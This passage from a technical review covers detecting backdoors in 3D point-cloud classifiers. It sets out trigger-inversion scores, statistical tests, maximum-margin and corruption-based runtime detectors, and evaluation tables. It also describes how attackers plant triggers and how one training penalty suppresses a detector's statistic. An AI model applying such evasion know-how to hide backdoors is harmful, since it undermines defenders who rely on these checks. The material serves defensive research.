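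**Agreement, *w*,** measures how well searches on single source samples match the location found for all the samples together. If the network has learned to respond to one location, that location should work for each sample separately, and the single-sample searches should end up near it. Without a planted trigger, the most effective location differs from sample to sample. The location found for ten chairs together, for example, is then a compromise between them, and *w* is low.

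The agreement factor roughly doubles the computation if the number of steps and restarts stays the same, because the search on ten clouds is repeated as ten searches on one cloud each. In a single-cloud search, the requirement that 90% of labels change means that the one label must change.

In a hypothetical example, two source classes both have *r<sub>s</sub>* = 0.10, so distance alone can't separate them. The first has a planted trigger, with *r<sub>t</sub>* = 0.40 and *w* = 0.9, and scores 3.6. The second has an intrinsic backdoor that lies close to the target objects, with *r<sub>t</sub>* = 0.12 and *w* = 0.5, and scores 0.6.

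### From the highest score to a verdict

A score of 3.6 means nothing by itself, because the scale depends on the network and the data. The defender has no clean network for comparison either, since anyone who had one would simply use it. The comparison has to come from the other classes of the suspect network, in five steps:

1. Find the source class with the highest score, *r*<sub>max</sub>, and note its suspected target.
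2. Set aside the scores of all classes that voted for that target, including the highest. Call their number *J*.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution to the remaining *K* − *J* scores. This is a skewed distribution on the positive numbers, with one parameter for its shape and one for its scale. It serves as the null distribution, a description of the scores that unattacked classes produce.
4. With *G* for the share of this distribution that lies below a given value, compute

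$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K-J}$$

5. If *p* is below 0.05, report a backdoor with the suspected target.

The exponent corrects for having picked out the highest score. *G*(*r*<sub>max</sub>) is the probability that one unattacked class scores below *r*<sub>max</sub>, so raising it to the power *K* − *J* gives the probability that *K* − *J* independent unattacked classes all score below *r*<sub>max</sub>. *p* is therefore the probability that at least one of them would reach *r*<sub>max</sub> by chance.

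For ModelNet40, *K* = 40. If two classes vote for the suspected target, *J* = 2 and 38 scores remain. An alarm then requires

$$G(r_{\max}) > 0.95^{1/38} \approx 0.99865$$

so the highest score must lie beyond about the 99.87th percentile of the null distribution. In a normal distribution, that would be three standard deviations above the mean. Without the correction, the defender would raise an alarm at the 95th percentile, and at least one of 38 innocent scores would exceed that 86% of the time.

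The second step is needed because a backdoor rarely affects only the source class the attacker chose. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) described the image detector on which the point-cloud version builds in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. They found that a trigger planted for one source class often sends other classes to the same target, which they call collateral damage. In the point-cloud experiments, a backdoor planted to turn night stands into tables gave two source classes abnormally high scores, both with "table" as the suspected target. Keeping the second class's score in the fit would have stretched the tail of the null distribution and made the highest score look less unusual. In the image experiments, fitting the null distribution to all scores reduced the detection rate for three groups of backdoored networks from between 92%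 and 100% to between 44% and 52%.

The weakest part of the test is the tail of the fitted distribution. Out of 38 scores, an average of only 0.05 would lie beyond the 99.87th percentile, so the defender almost never has data there and must rely on the shape of the fitted curve. A Gamma distribution reaches its 99.87th percentile at 6.6 times its mean if its shape parameter is 1, but at 3.2 times its mean if the parameter is 4. For the image detector, Xiang and colleagues note that other one-tailed distributions, such as the exponential or the inverse Gaussian, could also be used.

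### Nine backdoored networks and their clean twins

Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on seven attacks from their earlier paper, one for each of seven pairs of source and target class from ModelNet40. The trigger was always 32 points scattered randomly over a small sphere. Each attack added 15 poisoned samples to 8,843 clean ones, or 0.17% of the training set. The team trained a PointNet for each attack, plus a PointNet++ and a DGCNN for the attack that makes networks classify chairs as toilets. For each of these nine networks, they also trained a clean network with the same settings. The table gives the *p*-values.

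| Planted backdoor | Network | *p*, backdoored | *p*, clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair → toilet | PointNet | 0.0033 | 0.38 |
| vase → curtain | PointNet | below 10<sup>−323</sup> | 0.19 |
| laptop → chair | PointNet | below 10<sup>−323</sup> | 0.20 |
| night stand → table | PointNet | below 10<sup>−323</sup> | 0.22 |
| sofa → monitor | PointNet | 0.054 | 0.27 |
| cone → lamp | PointNet | 0.00076 | 0.33 |
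| airplane → wardrobe | PointNet | below 10<sup>−323</sup> | 0.093 |
| chair → toilet | PointNet++ | 5.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 0.99 |
| chair → toilet | DGCNN | 0.0019 | 0.18 |

At the usual *p*-value threshold of 0.05, the detector caught eight of the nine backdoors, named the correct target for each of the eight, and flagged no clean network. It narrowly missed the sofa attack. The smallest *p*-values are too small for the software to represent. They show only that a score lay far outside the rest, and they aren't reliable as probabilities because the curve used to calculate them was fitted to fewer than 40 scores.

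The team also ran the test with parts of the score left out. Counting the *p*-values below 0.05 gives these totals:

| Score | Backdoored networks caught (of 9) | Clean networks flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*r<sub>s</sub>*, distance to source only | 7 | 4 |
| *r<sub>t</sub>*/*r<sub>s</sub>*, without agreement | 6 | 2 |
| *w*/*r<sub>s</sub>*, without distance to target | 8 | 4 |
| *w* *r<sub>t</sub>*/*r<sub>s</sub>*, full score | 8 | 0 |

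Distance alone caught most of the backdoors, but it also flagged nearly half of the clean networks, so it is unreliable as evidence of planting. The clean PointNet++ had a *p*-value of 0.000008 on distance alone, lower than six of the nine backdoored networks. With the full score, its *p*-value was 0.99. Intrinsic backdoors can also hide planted ones. On distance alone, the sofa and cone attacks both had *p*-values of 0.24. The team attributes this to other classes scoring so high that the planted trigger didn't stand out.

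The two added factors correct different errors. Without agreement, the test flagged two clean PointNets that the full score cleared. Without the distance to the target, it flagged four clean networks but caught the sofa attack, with a *p*-value of 0.014. Multiplying the score by *r<sub>t</sub>* removed those false alarms but raised the sofa attack's *p*-value to 0.054, causing the only miss, presumably because the trigger near the sofas lay close to where monitors have points. The sofa backdoor was as strong as the night stand backdoor, which the detector caught easily, since both had a success rate of 95%.

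### How much nine pairs can establish

With eight detections out of nine, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 52% to nearly 100%. With no false alarms in nine networks, the interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0% to 34%. The improvement over distance alone is also less certain than it looks in the table. The full score and distance alone disagree on four clean networks, and the full score is correct each time. But if both were equally prone to false alarms, four disagreements would all favor the same score one time in eight.

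These intervals also assume nine independent trials, but all the networks learned from the same data set, and seven are clean PointNets that differ in little besides the randomness of training. The *p*-values of these seven networks, based on distance alone, ranged from 0.016 to 0.36, so retraining on the same data can create or remove an apparent backdoor.

The *p*-values of the clean networks also look too low. If the null distribution were right, they would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, but eight of the nine are below 0.4, and the average is 0.32. One possible cause is the second step of the test, which fits the null distribution without the highest score. On a clean network, that score belongs to the null distribution, so the curve fitted without it may fall off too quickly. The 2019 image detector corrects for this by treating the remaining scores as a sample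 cut off above a certain value, and its *p*-values on 25 clean networks averaged 0.59. If the low *p*-values for point clouds are not due to chance, the real false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.05 is higher than 5%.

All nine attacks used the same kind of trigger and a single source class, and none tried to evade the detector. An attacker who knew how the score worked could try to manipulate *r<sub>t</sub>* by putting the trigger where target objects usually have points. The tested attacks may already do this to some extent, since the attacker chose each location partly because it raised the probability of the target class on a clean stand-in network. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists triggers designed to look like benign data patterns among the cases in which trigger inversion struggles. Similar classes pose a related problem, which Xiang and colleagues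 left unsolved in their work on images. They warn that two classes can be so alike that a tiny change turns one into the other, even though the network rarely confuses them on clean data.

The test also needs many classes. Xiang and colleagues had built a data set from KITTI with only two classes, vehicles and humans, and planted successful backdoors in both directions. With *K* = 2, setting aside the highest score leaves at most one for the fit, so the detector can't examine networks trained on this data set. Even ten classes would leave only about eight scores. The team had criticized Neural Cleanse for basing its verdict on one number per class. Their point-cloud detector also relies on one number per class, but this is tolerable with 40 classes.

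### An all-to-one attack leaves no comparison

Excluding classes that vote for the same target works well when there are one or two of them. In an all-to-one attack on ModelNet40 whose trigger sends every class to "toilet", however, a successful search finds a location near the trigger for each of the other 39 classes, and all 39 vote for "toilet". The second step then excludes all 39, leaving only the toilet class's score for fitting the null distribution.

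A single score can't determine the two parameters of a Gamma distribution. The best fit shrinks to a spike at that score, so any higher score looks impossible and any lower one looks normal. The exponent *K* − *J* also falls to 1, which lowers the threshold from the 99.87th percentile to the 95th, though the percentiles are no longer meaningful. Keeping the 39 classes in the fit doesn't help, because they then make up almost the whole null distribution and the highest score among them looks typical.

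The outcome would probably be less extreme in practice. For some source classes, an intrinsic weak spot might lie closer than the trigger, so their votes would go to something else and their scores would stay in the fit. But a handful of scores is still a poor basis for judging the far tail, and a more effective backdoor leaves fewer of them. The experiments don't settle this, because every attack in them had one source class, whereas most attacks on point clouds are all-to-one.

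The problem comes from running only one search per source class. The 2019 image detector recovers a trigger for every ordered pair of classes, which gives *K*(*K* − 1) scores. An attack with a single target can affect at most *K* − 1 of them, so at least (*K* − 1)² unaffected scores remain for the fit. That is 81 of 90 for ten classes and 1,521 of 1,560 for forty. The detector caught all 25 image networks in which the trigger worked on every class except the target. A point-cloud defender could do the same by running a search for every ordered pair.

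A remedy that needs less computation would be to add one search per target class, as in Neural Cleanse, so that an all-to-one attack would affect one score in 40. The original search would still be needed, because variants of Neural Cleanse caught only 16% to 64% of the backdoors with a single source class in the image experiments. Running both would take 80 searches, half of them on many more samples. A defender could also check the votes before fitting a distribution. It is suspicious if 39 of the 40 votes go to the same target, though the defender would need to know how often one class gets most of the votes in a clean network. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on point clouds.

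### Later evidence

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the nine-pair experiment. *CloudFort* describes the detector as earlier work. Ning and colleagues omit the detector from their overview of point-cloud defenses, and it could not have found their trigger because that trigger adds no points. Shan and colleagues use inserted spheres, the kind of trigger the search was designed to find, but the only defense they review is removing outlying points before training.

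The closest thing to a re-test of the point-cloud score is a re-test of PT-RED, a 2019 image detector that scores each pair of classes by trigger size alone. PT-RED originally cleared all 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks. When Xiang and colleagues ran it again for *UMD*, with a different network architecture and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean networks for CIFAR-10, 20% for Imagenette (ten classes of larger photos) and 80% for GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic signs). Both papers have the same first author, so hostility to the method can't explain the difference. PT-RED has no counterpart to *r<sub>t</sub>* or *w*, so the result is weak evidence about the full point-cloud score. It does show that a detector can raise no false alarms on 25 clean networks of one kind and many on others, and the point-cloud score was tested on only nine clean networks.

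Instead of the two extra factors, *UMD* measures how often the trigger recovered for one pair of classes also works for other pairs. Triggers recovered from a planted backdoor should be largely interchangeable, whereas an intrinsic weak spot between two classes usually has no effect on a third. *UMD* groups the pairs whose triggers work for one another and compares the median size of those triggers with the median for all remaining pairs. On the three image data sets, it cleared 80% to 90% of the clean networks and caught 90% to 95% of the all-to-one attacks. This check would be easy to apply to a recovered location, since the defender only has to add the point to samples of other classes, but the published tests use images.

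A more recent method, from *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), changes the search instead of the score. Yang, Miller and Kesidis observe that both ordinary features and the trigger provide evidence for a backdoor's target class, while other classes have only their ordinary features. They use a few clean samples to learn which internal features identify a class, then penalize the search whenever its candidate trigger produces those features. This leaves little to find for most classes, but the trigger remains for the attacker's target. *r<sub>t</sub>* serves a similar purpose, but it is applied only after the search has chosen a location, so it can't recover a planted trigger if the search chose a closer intrinsic one. A penalty during the search could recover it. Yang and colleagues report better detection with several existing image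 detectors, including Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, but have not tried the method on point clouds.

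## Trigger inversion beyond inserted points

The location search has a single unknown, a point in space, so it can find only triggers that occupy a place. A rotated chair has no such place. The same idea carries over if the defender writes down another family of changes *G<sub>φ</sub>*, where *φ* stands for the numbers that select one change from the family, and a cost *C(φ)* that measures how large the change is:

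$$\min_{\varphi}\; C(\varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G_\varphi(X)) = t\big] \ge \pi$$

Here *D* contains clean samples from outside the target class *t*. The earlier problem is the special case where *φ* is a location and *C* is a distance.

Published work hardly goes beyond that case. In reviewing point-cloud defenses, Feng and colleagues cite only one that reverse-engineers triggers, the location search. Fan and colleagues point out that it can't handle their noisy rotation. The counts in the table follow from the attacks' published formulas and settings. The searches proposed below for moved points and shifted features are extrapolations from those formulas, and nobody seems to have run them.

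| Trigger | Unknowns shared by all samples | What else the defender must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted cluster | 3 coordinates | its shape and size |
| Rotation (PointBA-O) | 3 angles | nothing |
| Noisy rotation (NRBdoor) | 9 matrix entries | nothing |
| Local deformation (IRBA) | 7, or 97 if each of 16 anchors has its own rotation and scaling | number and position of the anchors |
| Spectral, whole shape (IBAPC) | 1,024 × 3 = 3,072 | how the attacker computed the spectrum |
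| Spectral, patches (SPBA) | 32 × 3 = 96 | size, number and choice of patches |
| Feature shift (SRBA) | 3 for normals, 1 for intensity | which points it affects |
| Autoencoder residue (iBA) | no common pattern | the autoencoder |

### A sweep over rotations

A rotation has only three angles, so the defender can search over them directly, without gradients. The defender applies the same rotation *A* to every clean sample and records, for each class *t*, the share *q<sub>t</sub>(A)* of samples from other classes that the network now labels *t*. If the network has a rotation backdoor, this share should approach the attack success rate for the target class when *A* is close to the attacker's rotation.

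With ten samples from each class of ModelNet40, a sweep around the vertical axis in steps of 1° takes 359 × 400 = 143,600 evaluations of the network. Covering all three axes from −15° to 15° in steps of 5° takes 136,800. The location search needs about 12 million evaluations, plus gradients, so either sweep requires around 1% as much computation. The published triggers turn objects by 5° or 10° and lie within both ranges.

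NRBdoor has nine unknowns because its matrix also stretches and shears. Fan and colleagues did not use gradients to choose the matrix. They argue that gradients are usually unavailable because the feature transformation isn't continuous, so they generated random candidates and scored them with short training runs. The defender's task is easier, since the network is already trained. In PointNet, the loss *ℓ* has a gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* with respect to each moved point, and the chain rule gives the gradient for the matrix:

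$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R} = \sum_i g_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

A defender could also try every matrix the published recipe allows. For DGCNN, the recipe spreads four 0.1 units of noise over the matrix's nine entries, which gives 495 possible matrices. An attacker could avoid this enumeration by using finer steps, but the gradient search would still find the matrix.

False alarms are the harder problem. Most objects in ModelNet40 share a standard pose, and a network trained without tilted objects doesn't learn to recognize them reliably. Even a clean network will therefore misclassify some rotated objects, and at some angle it may assign many of them to the same wrong class. Feng and colleagues tested a 10° trigger but don't report how often a clean network mislabels objects turned by 10°. A defender would need that figure to set a threshold.

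The pattern of the errors may help more than their number. Natural errors should scatter over several classes and increase gradually with the angle. In an all-to-one attack, nearly all the errors go to one class, and they must appear abruptly, because the network has learned to label upright objects correctly and objects turned by 10° as the target. Another check is to compare rotations in opposite directions. Much furniture is left-right symmetric, so turning it by 10° one way gives the mirror image of turning it by 10° the other way, and a clean network should make about as many errors in each direction. A large difference would suggest a planted rotation, although a network that treats any tilt as the trigger would pass this check.

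Training with random rotations can defeat triggers that are pure rotations. Feng and colleagues found that random turns of up to 10° around the vertical axis cut the success rate of PointBA-O on PointNet++ from 96.68% to 7.66%, and Bian and colleagues found that its success rate fell to zero on DGCNN. A sweep for pure rotations is therefore most useful on networks trained without such turns, which are also the most likely to cause false alarms. NRBdoor is a better candidate for a search, because random rotation lowered its success rate by only about 5%. The matrix it applies is the product of a rotation and a symmetric stretch. If training has made the network insensitive to the rotation, the defender can search for the stretch alone, which has six unknowns.

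### Warps, spectra and shifted features

IRBA's warp varies smoothly with its rotation, scaling and width *h*, so gradient descent could adjust all of them. If the anchors share one rotation and one scaling, the defender has to find three angles, three scale factors and *h*. Bian and colleagues reproduced the attack with 16 anchors chosen by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. A defender can run the same procedure on clean samples. A different starting point may give different anchors, but this probably matters little because the warp averages over all of them. Giving each anchor its own rotation and scaling would cover more attacks, but the search would then have 97 parameters it could adjust to push a clean network into an error.

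The 3,072 unknowns of IBAPC need not rule out inversion, because attackers routinely solve this kind of problem. Feng and colleagues perform a form of trigger inversion when they update their trigger during training, using a loss that rewards the target label and penalizes the distance between the original and altered shapes. A defender could run the same optimization on the suspect network with its weights fixed.

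There is also a natural measure of size. The eigenvectors in *Φ* are orthonormal, so

$$\lVert \Phi\,\xi \rVert_F = \lVert \xi \rVert_F$$

The points move differently on every object, but the sum of their squared movements is always the same. A target class that needs an unusually small *ξ* would be suspicious.

One obstacle is that an eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, and the software returns only one of them. If the defender's software chooses a different sign from the attacker's on some objects, the corresponding rows of *ξ* change sign for those objects, and the defender can no longer find one *ξ* that fits all samples. A more basic obstacle is that the search can adjust thousands of numbers, so it may well find a small perturbation that fools a clean network. The size of *ξ* would then be a poor way to distinguish planted triggers from intrinsic ones.

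SPBA has only 96 shared unknowns, but the defender must also know which patches they apply to. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 patches from 32. A defender can narrow this to one by computing the published curvature score on clean samples and picking the same patches, but an attacker can easily change the selection rule. When Feng and colleagues chose patches at random, the average success rate fell only from 97.58% to 96.35%. On PointNet++, it stayed between 96.8% and 98.0% whether they altered one patch or all 32, and it was at least 97% for every patch size from 16 to 128 points, which corresponds to 48 to 384 unknowns. The defender could avoid choosing patches by applying the perturbation to all of them, but no experiment shows whether a network trained with 16 altered patches would respond.

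A feature shift needs the smallest search. Trying 200 values of the intensity shift on 400 clouds takes 80,000 evaluations. SRBA shifts only a spread-out subset of the points, but the simplest approach for a defender is to shift all of them. This might activate the backdoor more strongly, but it might also confuse a clean network that relies on intensity.

iBA offers no pattern to search for. The residue of its autoencoder differs from object to object, and what the poisoned samples share is the network that rebuilt them. On average, as Bian and colleagues found, the residue is strongest in the middle of the frequency range, but this is a statistical tendency and not something a defender can add to a clean sample. The defender could train a similar autoencoder, rebuild the clean samples with it and see whether their labels collapse into one class. That tests a single guess about the attacker's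 tool.

### One sphere, several targets

Even with inserted points, the search can fail if there is more than one target. Shan and colleagues assign each target class its own position for a small sphere, so the attacker picks the target by choosing where to put the sphere. Every sphere has the same radius, 0.05 in a cloud scaled to the unit cube, because larger spheres would be easier to see. For four targets, a greedy procedure that keeps the centers far apart puts two of them near opposite corners of the cube and the other two near the midpoints of the vertical edges that don't touch those corners. With 1% of the ModelNet40 training set poisoned, or about 25 samples per target, success rates on PointNet ranged from 90.5% to 99.2%.

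The spacing matters because the network also responds to spheres near the trained position. Shan and colleagues trained a PointNet with a sphere at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and then moved it. The success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 5% at a distance they give as 0.26, although the coordinates they list for that position put it at 0.35. They also derive the decline from a simplified model of training, in which a moved trigger's similarity to the poisoned samples shrinks with distance *d* as

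$$\exp(-\gamma L^2 d^2)$$

where *γ* and *L* are constants of the model. Both results suit a location search, since they indicate that the network learns where the sphere is.

However, the search keeps only one location per source class, and all four spheres work on objects of every class. For chairs, it returns whichever working location is closest to the chairs. Tall, flat and wide objects come close to different corners and edges of the cube, so the votes would probably split among the four targets. Suppose ten of the 40 classes vote for each target. The statistical test then sets aside the ten classes that voted for the target with the highest score and fits its null distribution to the other 30, whose scores also come from planted triggers. The highest score looks ordinary against that distribution, so the test clears the network. This is a prediction based on how the test works, not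 an experimental result.

Searching once per target class should work better, because four of the 40 scores would then stand out. The defender would have to compare the scores with the median, or with a distribution fitted after removing several high scores. Removing only the highest would leave the other three backdoor scores in the comparison.

A second version of the attack uses two spheres per target, which share *x* and *y* coordinates but differ in *z*. On ModelNet40, it raised the success rates on PointNet to at least 98.8%. A single added point may not activate this trigger, so the defender may need to search for two locations at once.

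### Testing the network without modeling the trigger

All these searches depend on a guess about the trigger's form. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid the guess by examining only the network's raw scores. For each class *c*, they look for the input that gives *c* the largest possible lead over its closest rival:

$$r_c = \max_{X \in \mathcal{X}} \Big[ z_c(X) - \max_{k \ne c} z_k(X) \Big]$$

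The set 𝒳 contains all valid inputs, including ones that resemble no real object. Gradient ascent starts from random inputs, 30 per class in the main image experiments, and the largest result is the class's maximum-margin statistic. The method needs the model's weights but no clean samples. Wang and colleagues test the largest class statistic with the same kind of *p*-value as the location-based detector, but leave only that statistic out of the Gamma fit.

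The reasoning is that ordinary features of a class vary from sample to sample, whereas a trigger recurs. The network overfits to it, which raises the target's score and lowers the others. A linear classifier with scores *w<sub>k</sub>·x* shows the effect. Suppose it labels every training sample correctly with a margin of at least *τ*. For a clean sample *x* of source class *s*, and the same sample with a trigger *v* added and the label changed to *t*,

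$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot(x+v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (*w<sub>t</sub>* − *w<sub>s</sub>*)·*v* ≥ 2*τ*. The trigger alone must favor the target class over the source class by at least twice the margin required of an ordinary sample, because it must first cancel the evidence for the source class. Deep networks aren't linear, so this derivation motivates the test but doesn't prove that it works.

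On CIFAR-10 images, the test worked well against two kinds of trigger that defeat most inversion methods. Wang and colleagues detected all ten networks with WaNet backdoors, which smoothly warp the whole image much as IRBA warps a shape, and eight of ten networks with triggers generated separately for each image. These attacks are the closest available analogies to IRBA and iBA.

Wang and colleagues ran the test on point clouds only with inserted points. Using ten clean DGCNNs and ten with the backdoor of Xiang and colleagues, they detected seven of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. The attack succeeded 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic backdoors explain the weaker result. With so few networks, the 95% confidence intervals run from 35% to 93% for detections and from 3% to 56% for false alarms. These intervals are too wide to show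 whether the location-based detector, which detected eight of nine backdoored networks and flagged none of nine clean ones, is better.

There seems to be no published test of MM-BD on point-cloud networks with geometric or feature-shift triggers, and the analogy with images may not hold for rotation. Gradient ascent can build an exaggerated ball out of random points, but a rotation is defined relative to an object's usual pose, and random points contain no object to rotate. The ascent may also increase the margin indefinitely by moving points outward unless the defender confines them to a box or sphere, so the choice of limits could affect the detection result.

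A defender can also avoid inverting the trigger by training many networks with and without backdoors, then training a classifier to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, META, only on CIFAR-10, where it took 32 hours. It detected 83% of the networks with a patch trigger but at most 10% of those with a one-pixel trigger, which it wasn't designed for. For point clouds, the defender would have to include every family in the table among the training examples.

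MM-BD computes one statistic per target class, so an all-to-one attack on ModelNet40 affects only one statistic and leaves 39 for comparison. Four STONE targets would again leave three inflated values in the null distribution. MM-BD also leaves the highest score out of the fit, a weakness it shares with the location-based detector. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, MM-BD flagged 11.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fitting only nine values. On CIFAR-100, with 99 values, they had no false alarms in 30 networks.

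An attacker who trains the network can also suppress the statistic directly. Wang and colleagues added a penalty that lowers the target's maximum margin and raises those of the other classes. The backdoor still worked 96% of the time, but *p* rose to 0.34. One epoch of this training took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all 60 epochs of ordinary training, and the time grows with the number of classes. Attackers using IBAPC or SPBA already control the training, so they could add this penalty if they accepted the longer training time.

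## Corruption tests that flag poisoned inputs at runtime

Trigger inversion and the maximum-margin test both require access to the network's internals. An operator who sees only the predicted labels can test each input as it arrives by corrupting it with increasing severity and noting when the label changes. If a trigger determines the label, the label should change under different kinds of corruption than an ordinary object's would. The test doesn't require guessing the trigger's form, so in principle it covers triggers that move points as well as those that add them.

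### TeCo, the image version

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of test for images, called TeCo. It applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise and blur, each at severities 1 to 5. For each corruption, TeCo records the lowest severity that changes the predicted label, or 6 if none does. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

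On a clean image, most corruptions change the label at similar severities, so the deviation in severity is small. On a triggered image, some corruptions destroy the trigger immediately and others hardly affect it, so the deviation is larger. TeCo needs only the predicted labels, not probabilities or clean samples.

Liu and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.943 and an average F1 of 0.939 for TeCo across seven attacks, five data sets and four architectures. For WaNet, a backdoor attack that warps the whole image, the AUC ranged from 0.888 to 0.987. The F1 is optimistic because they used the best threshold for each case. With the threshold fixed at 1 in every case, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly.

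### How clean point clouds respond to damage

The point-cloud counterpart of these image corruptions is ModelNet40-C, a damaged copy of the ModelNet40 test set. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this set, which applies 15 corruptions, each in five versions. The table gives the error rates, in percent, of three networks without backdoors, averaged over the five versions.

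| Corruption | What it does | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Occlusion | keeps only the surface visible from one side | 52.3 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| LiDAR | does the same and arranges the points in scan lines | 54.9 | 66.5 | 81.0 |
| Density increase | adds points to a few local clusters | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Density decrease | thins out a few local clusters | 11.6 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
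| Cutout | deletes clusters of 50 points | 12.0 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| Uniform noise | shifts every point a little | 12.4 | 20.4 | 14.6 |
| Gaussian noise | shifts every point a little | 14.4 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Impulse noise | shifts some points by a larger, fixed amount | 29.1 | 35.1 | 24.9 |
| Upsampling | adds points close to existing ones | 14.0 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Background noise | scatters points through the surrounding cube | 93.6 | 18.6 | 53.1 |
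| Rotation | turns the object by up to 15° | 36.8 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| Shear | slants the object | 25.4 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| Free-form deformation | bends the object smoothly | 21.3 | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| RBF deformation | bends it with a different interpolation | 18.6 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Inverse RBF deformation | bends it with a third interpolation | 17.8 | 15.4 | 14.0 |

A runtime test can't readily use the first two corruptions, which leaves 13. Sun and colleagues generate those two by tracing rays against the original surface model, which an operator who receives only points doesn't have. The five versions also differ in viewing angle rather than severity, so there is no lowest severity to record.

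The TeCo team found that image detectors of this type don't work well on point clouds, and the table suggests why. TeCo assumes that a clean input is about equally robust to every corruption. But PointNet misclassifies 10.5% of clean objects after a density increase and 93.6% after background noise, so its robustness is uneven even on clean inputs. A standard deviation can't distinguish this natural unevenness from unevenness caused by a trigger.

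### PointCRT, step by step

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PointCRT*, therefore keep the individual severities instead of reducing them to a single number. The procedure for one input is:

1. Ask the network for the label of the undamaged cloud.
2. Apply one type of corruption at severity 1 and ask again. If the label is the same, go on to severity 2, and so on.
3. Record the lowest severity at which the label differs from the original one.
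4. Repeat for every type of corruption and collect the results in a list, the corruption robustness score.
5. Pass the list to a nonlinear classifier, which decides whether it looks like the list of a clean or a poisoned input.

In the following invented example, a PointNet has a backdoor that makes it label a chair as a toilet when a small ball is present. The example uses six corruptions for brevity. Like TeCo, it records 6 if the label never changes.

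| Corruption | Clean chair, labeled "chair" | Chair with ball, labeled "toilet" |
|---|---|---|
| Density decrease | 6 | 6 |
| Cutout | 6 | 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 6 |
| Background noise | 1 | 4 |
| Rotation | 3 | 1 |
| Free-form deformation | 4 | 3 |

Both columns contain the numbers 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6, so both have a standard deviation of 1.77. TeCo would give the two chairs the same score and flag both, since its threshold is 1. A classifier that takes the whole list as input can separate them with a rule such as "background noise above 2 and rotation below 2".

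Some of the entries depend on random choices and could easily differ in a second run on the same input. Feng and colleagues form their inserted ball from 3% of the points, about 31 of 1,024. Cutout deletes clusters around randomly chosen points, so any one deletion has only about a 3% chance of being centered on the ball. Averaging several runs would reduce this noise but multiply the computation.

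The test already requires considerable computation. With 13 corruptions at five severities, an input needs up to 1 + 13 × 5 = 66 evaluations of the network instead of the usual one. Stopping at the first change of label reduces this number, but least for the most robust inputs. In the example, each chair takes 24 of a possible 31 evaluations. A vehicle that classifies 100 objects per second would need up to 6,600 evaluations per second and would also have to generate the corrupted clouds.

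Fewer severity levels might be enough. When Liu and colleagues varied TeCo's highest severity from 1 to 5, its average AUC on images changed little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.055 for any data set and type of network. Using only severity 1 on point clouds would reduce the number of evaluations to 14, but each entry would then record only whether the label changed.

### Whether damage strengthens or weakens a trigger

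Researchers disagree about how triggered inputs respond to corruption. Ning and colleagues describe PointCRT as relying on triggers that survive corruption. Gao, Xia and Pan (2025) instead report in *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds* that corrupted poisoned samples return to their original class more readily than corrupted clean samples leave theirs. They attribute this to triggers being small and poisoned samples lying closer to the decision boundary.

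A simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose the object contributes an amount *a* of evidence for its true class, and the trigger contributes a larger amount *b* for the target class. Corruption leaves a share *α* of the object's evidence and a share *β* of the trigger's. The network keeps the target label as long as

$$\beta b > \alpha a$$

Gaussian noise blurs the edges of a chair but leaves a ball as a compact cluster in roughly the same place, so *α* falls more than *β* and the target label becomes more secure. Rotation has the opposite effect. Feng and colleagues center their ball at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with a radius of 0.05, so turning the cloud by 15° around the vertical axis moves the ball by 0.18, more than three times its radius. The chair is still recognizable, but the ball is no longer where it was during training. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the label returns to "chair" once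 the trigger has lost a third of its effect.

This agrees with what Liu and colleagues observed in images, where backdoored networks were very robust to some corruptions of triggered inputs and very vulnerable to others. It also means that PointCRT doesn't need triggers to be robust. *PointCRT* states the premise that clean samples' robustness to corruption stays fairly stable from one backdoored model to another. A poisoned sample can then stand out by being either more or less robust than a clean one.

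Poisoned inputs can change label at lower or higher severities than clean ones. A list of severities captures both cases, so the classifier has to be nonlinear. Suppose that under some corruption, clean objects change label at severity 3 or 4, objects with fragile triggers at 1, and objects with robust triggers never. Separating clean from poisoned objects then takes two cutoffs, one below the clean range and one above it. TeCo misses poisoned inputs whose label changes at severity 1 under every corruption or never changes under any, because the standard deviation of their severities is zero, which it treats as a sign of a clean input.

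PointCRT's score leaves out the label that replaces the original prediction under corruption, which is a useful clue. If Gao, Xia and Pan are right, different corruptions should often return a triggered chair to the same label, "chair". A clean chair already has that label, so its replacement labels should vary more, although similar classes would blur the distinction. The operator already has these labels, so recording them would take no extra evaluations.

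### The data behind the second classifier

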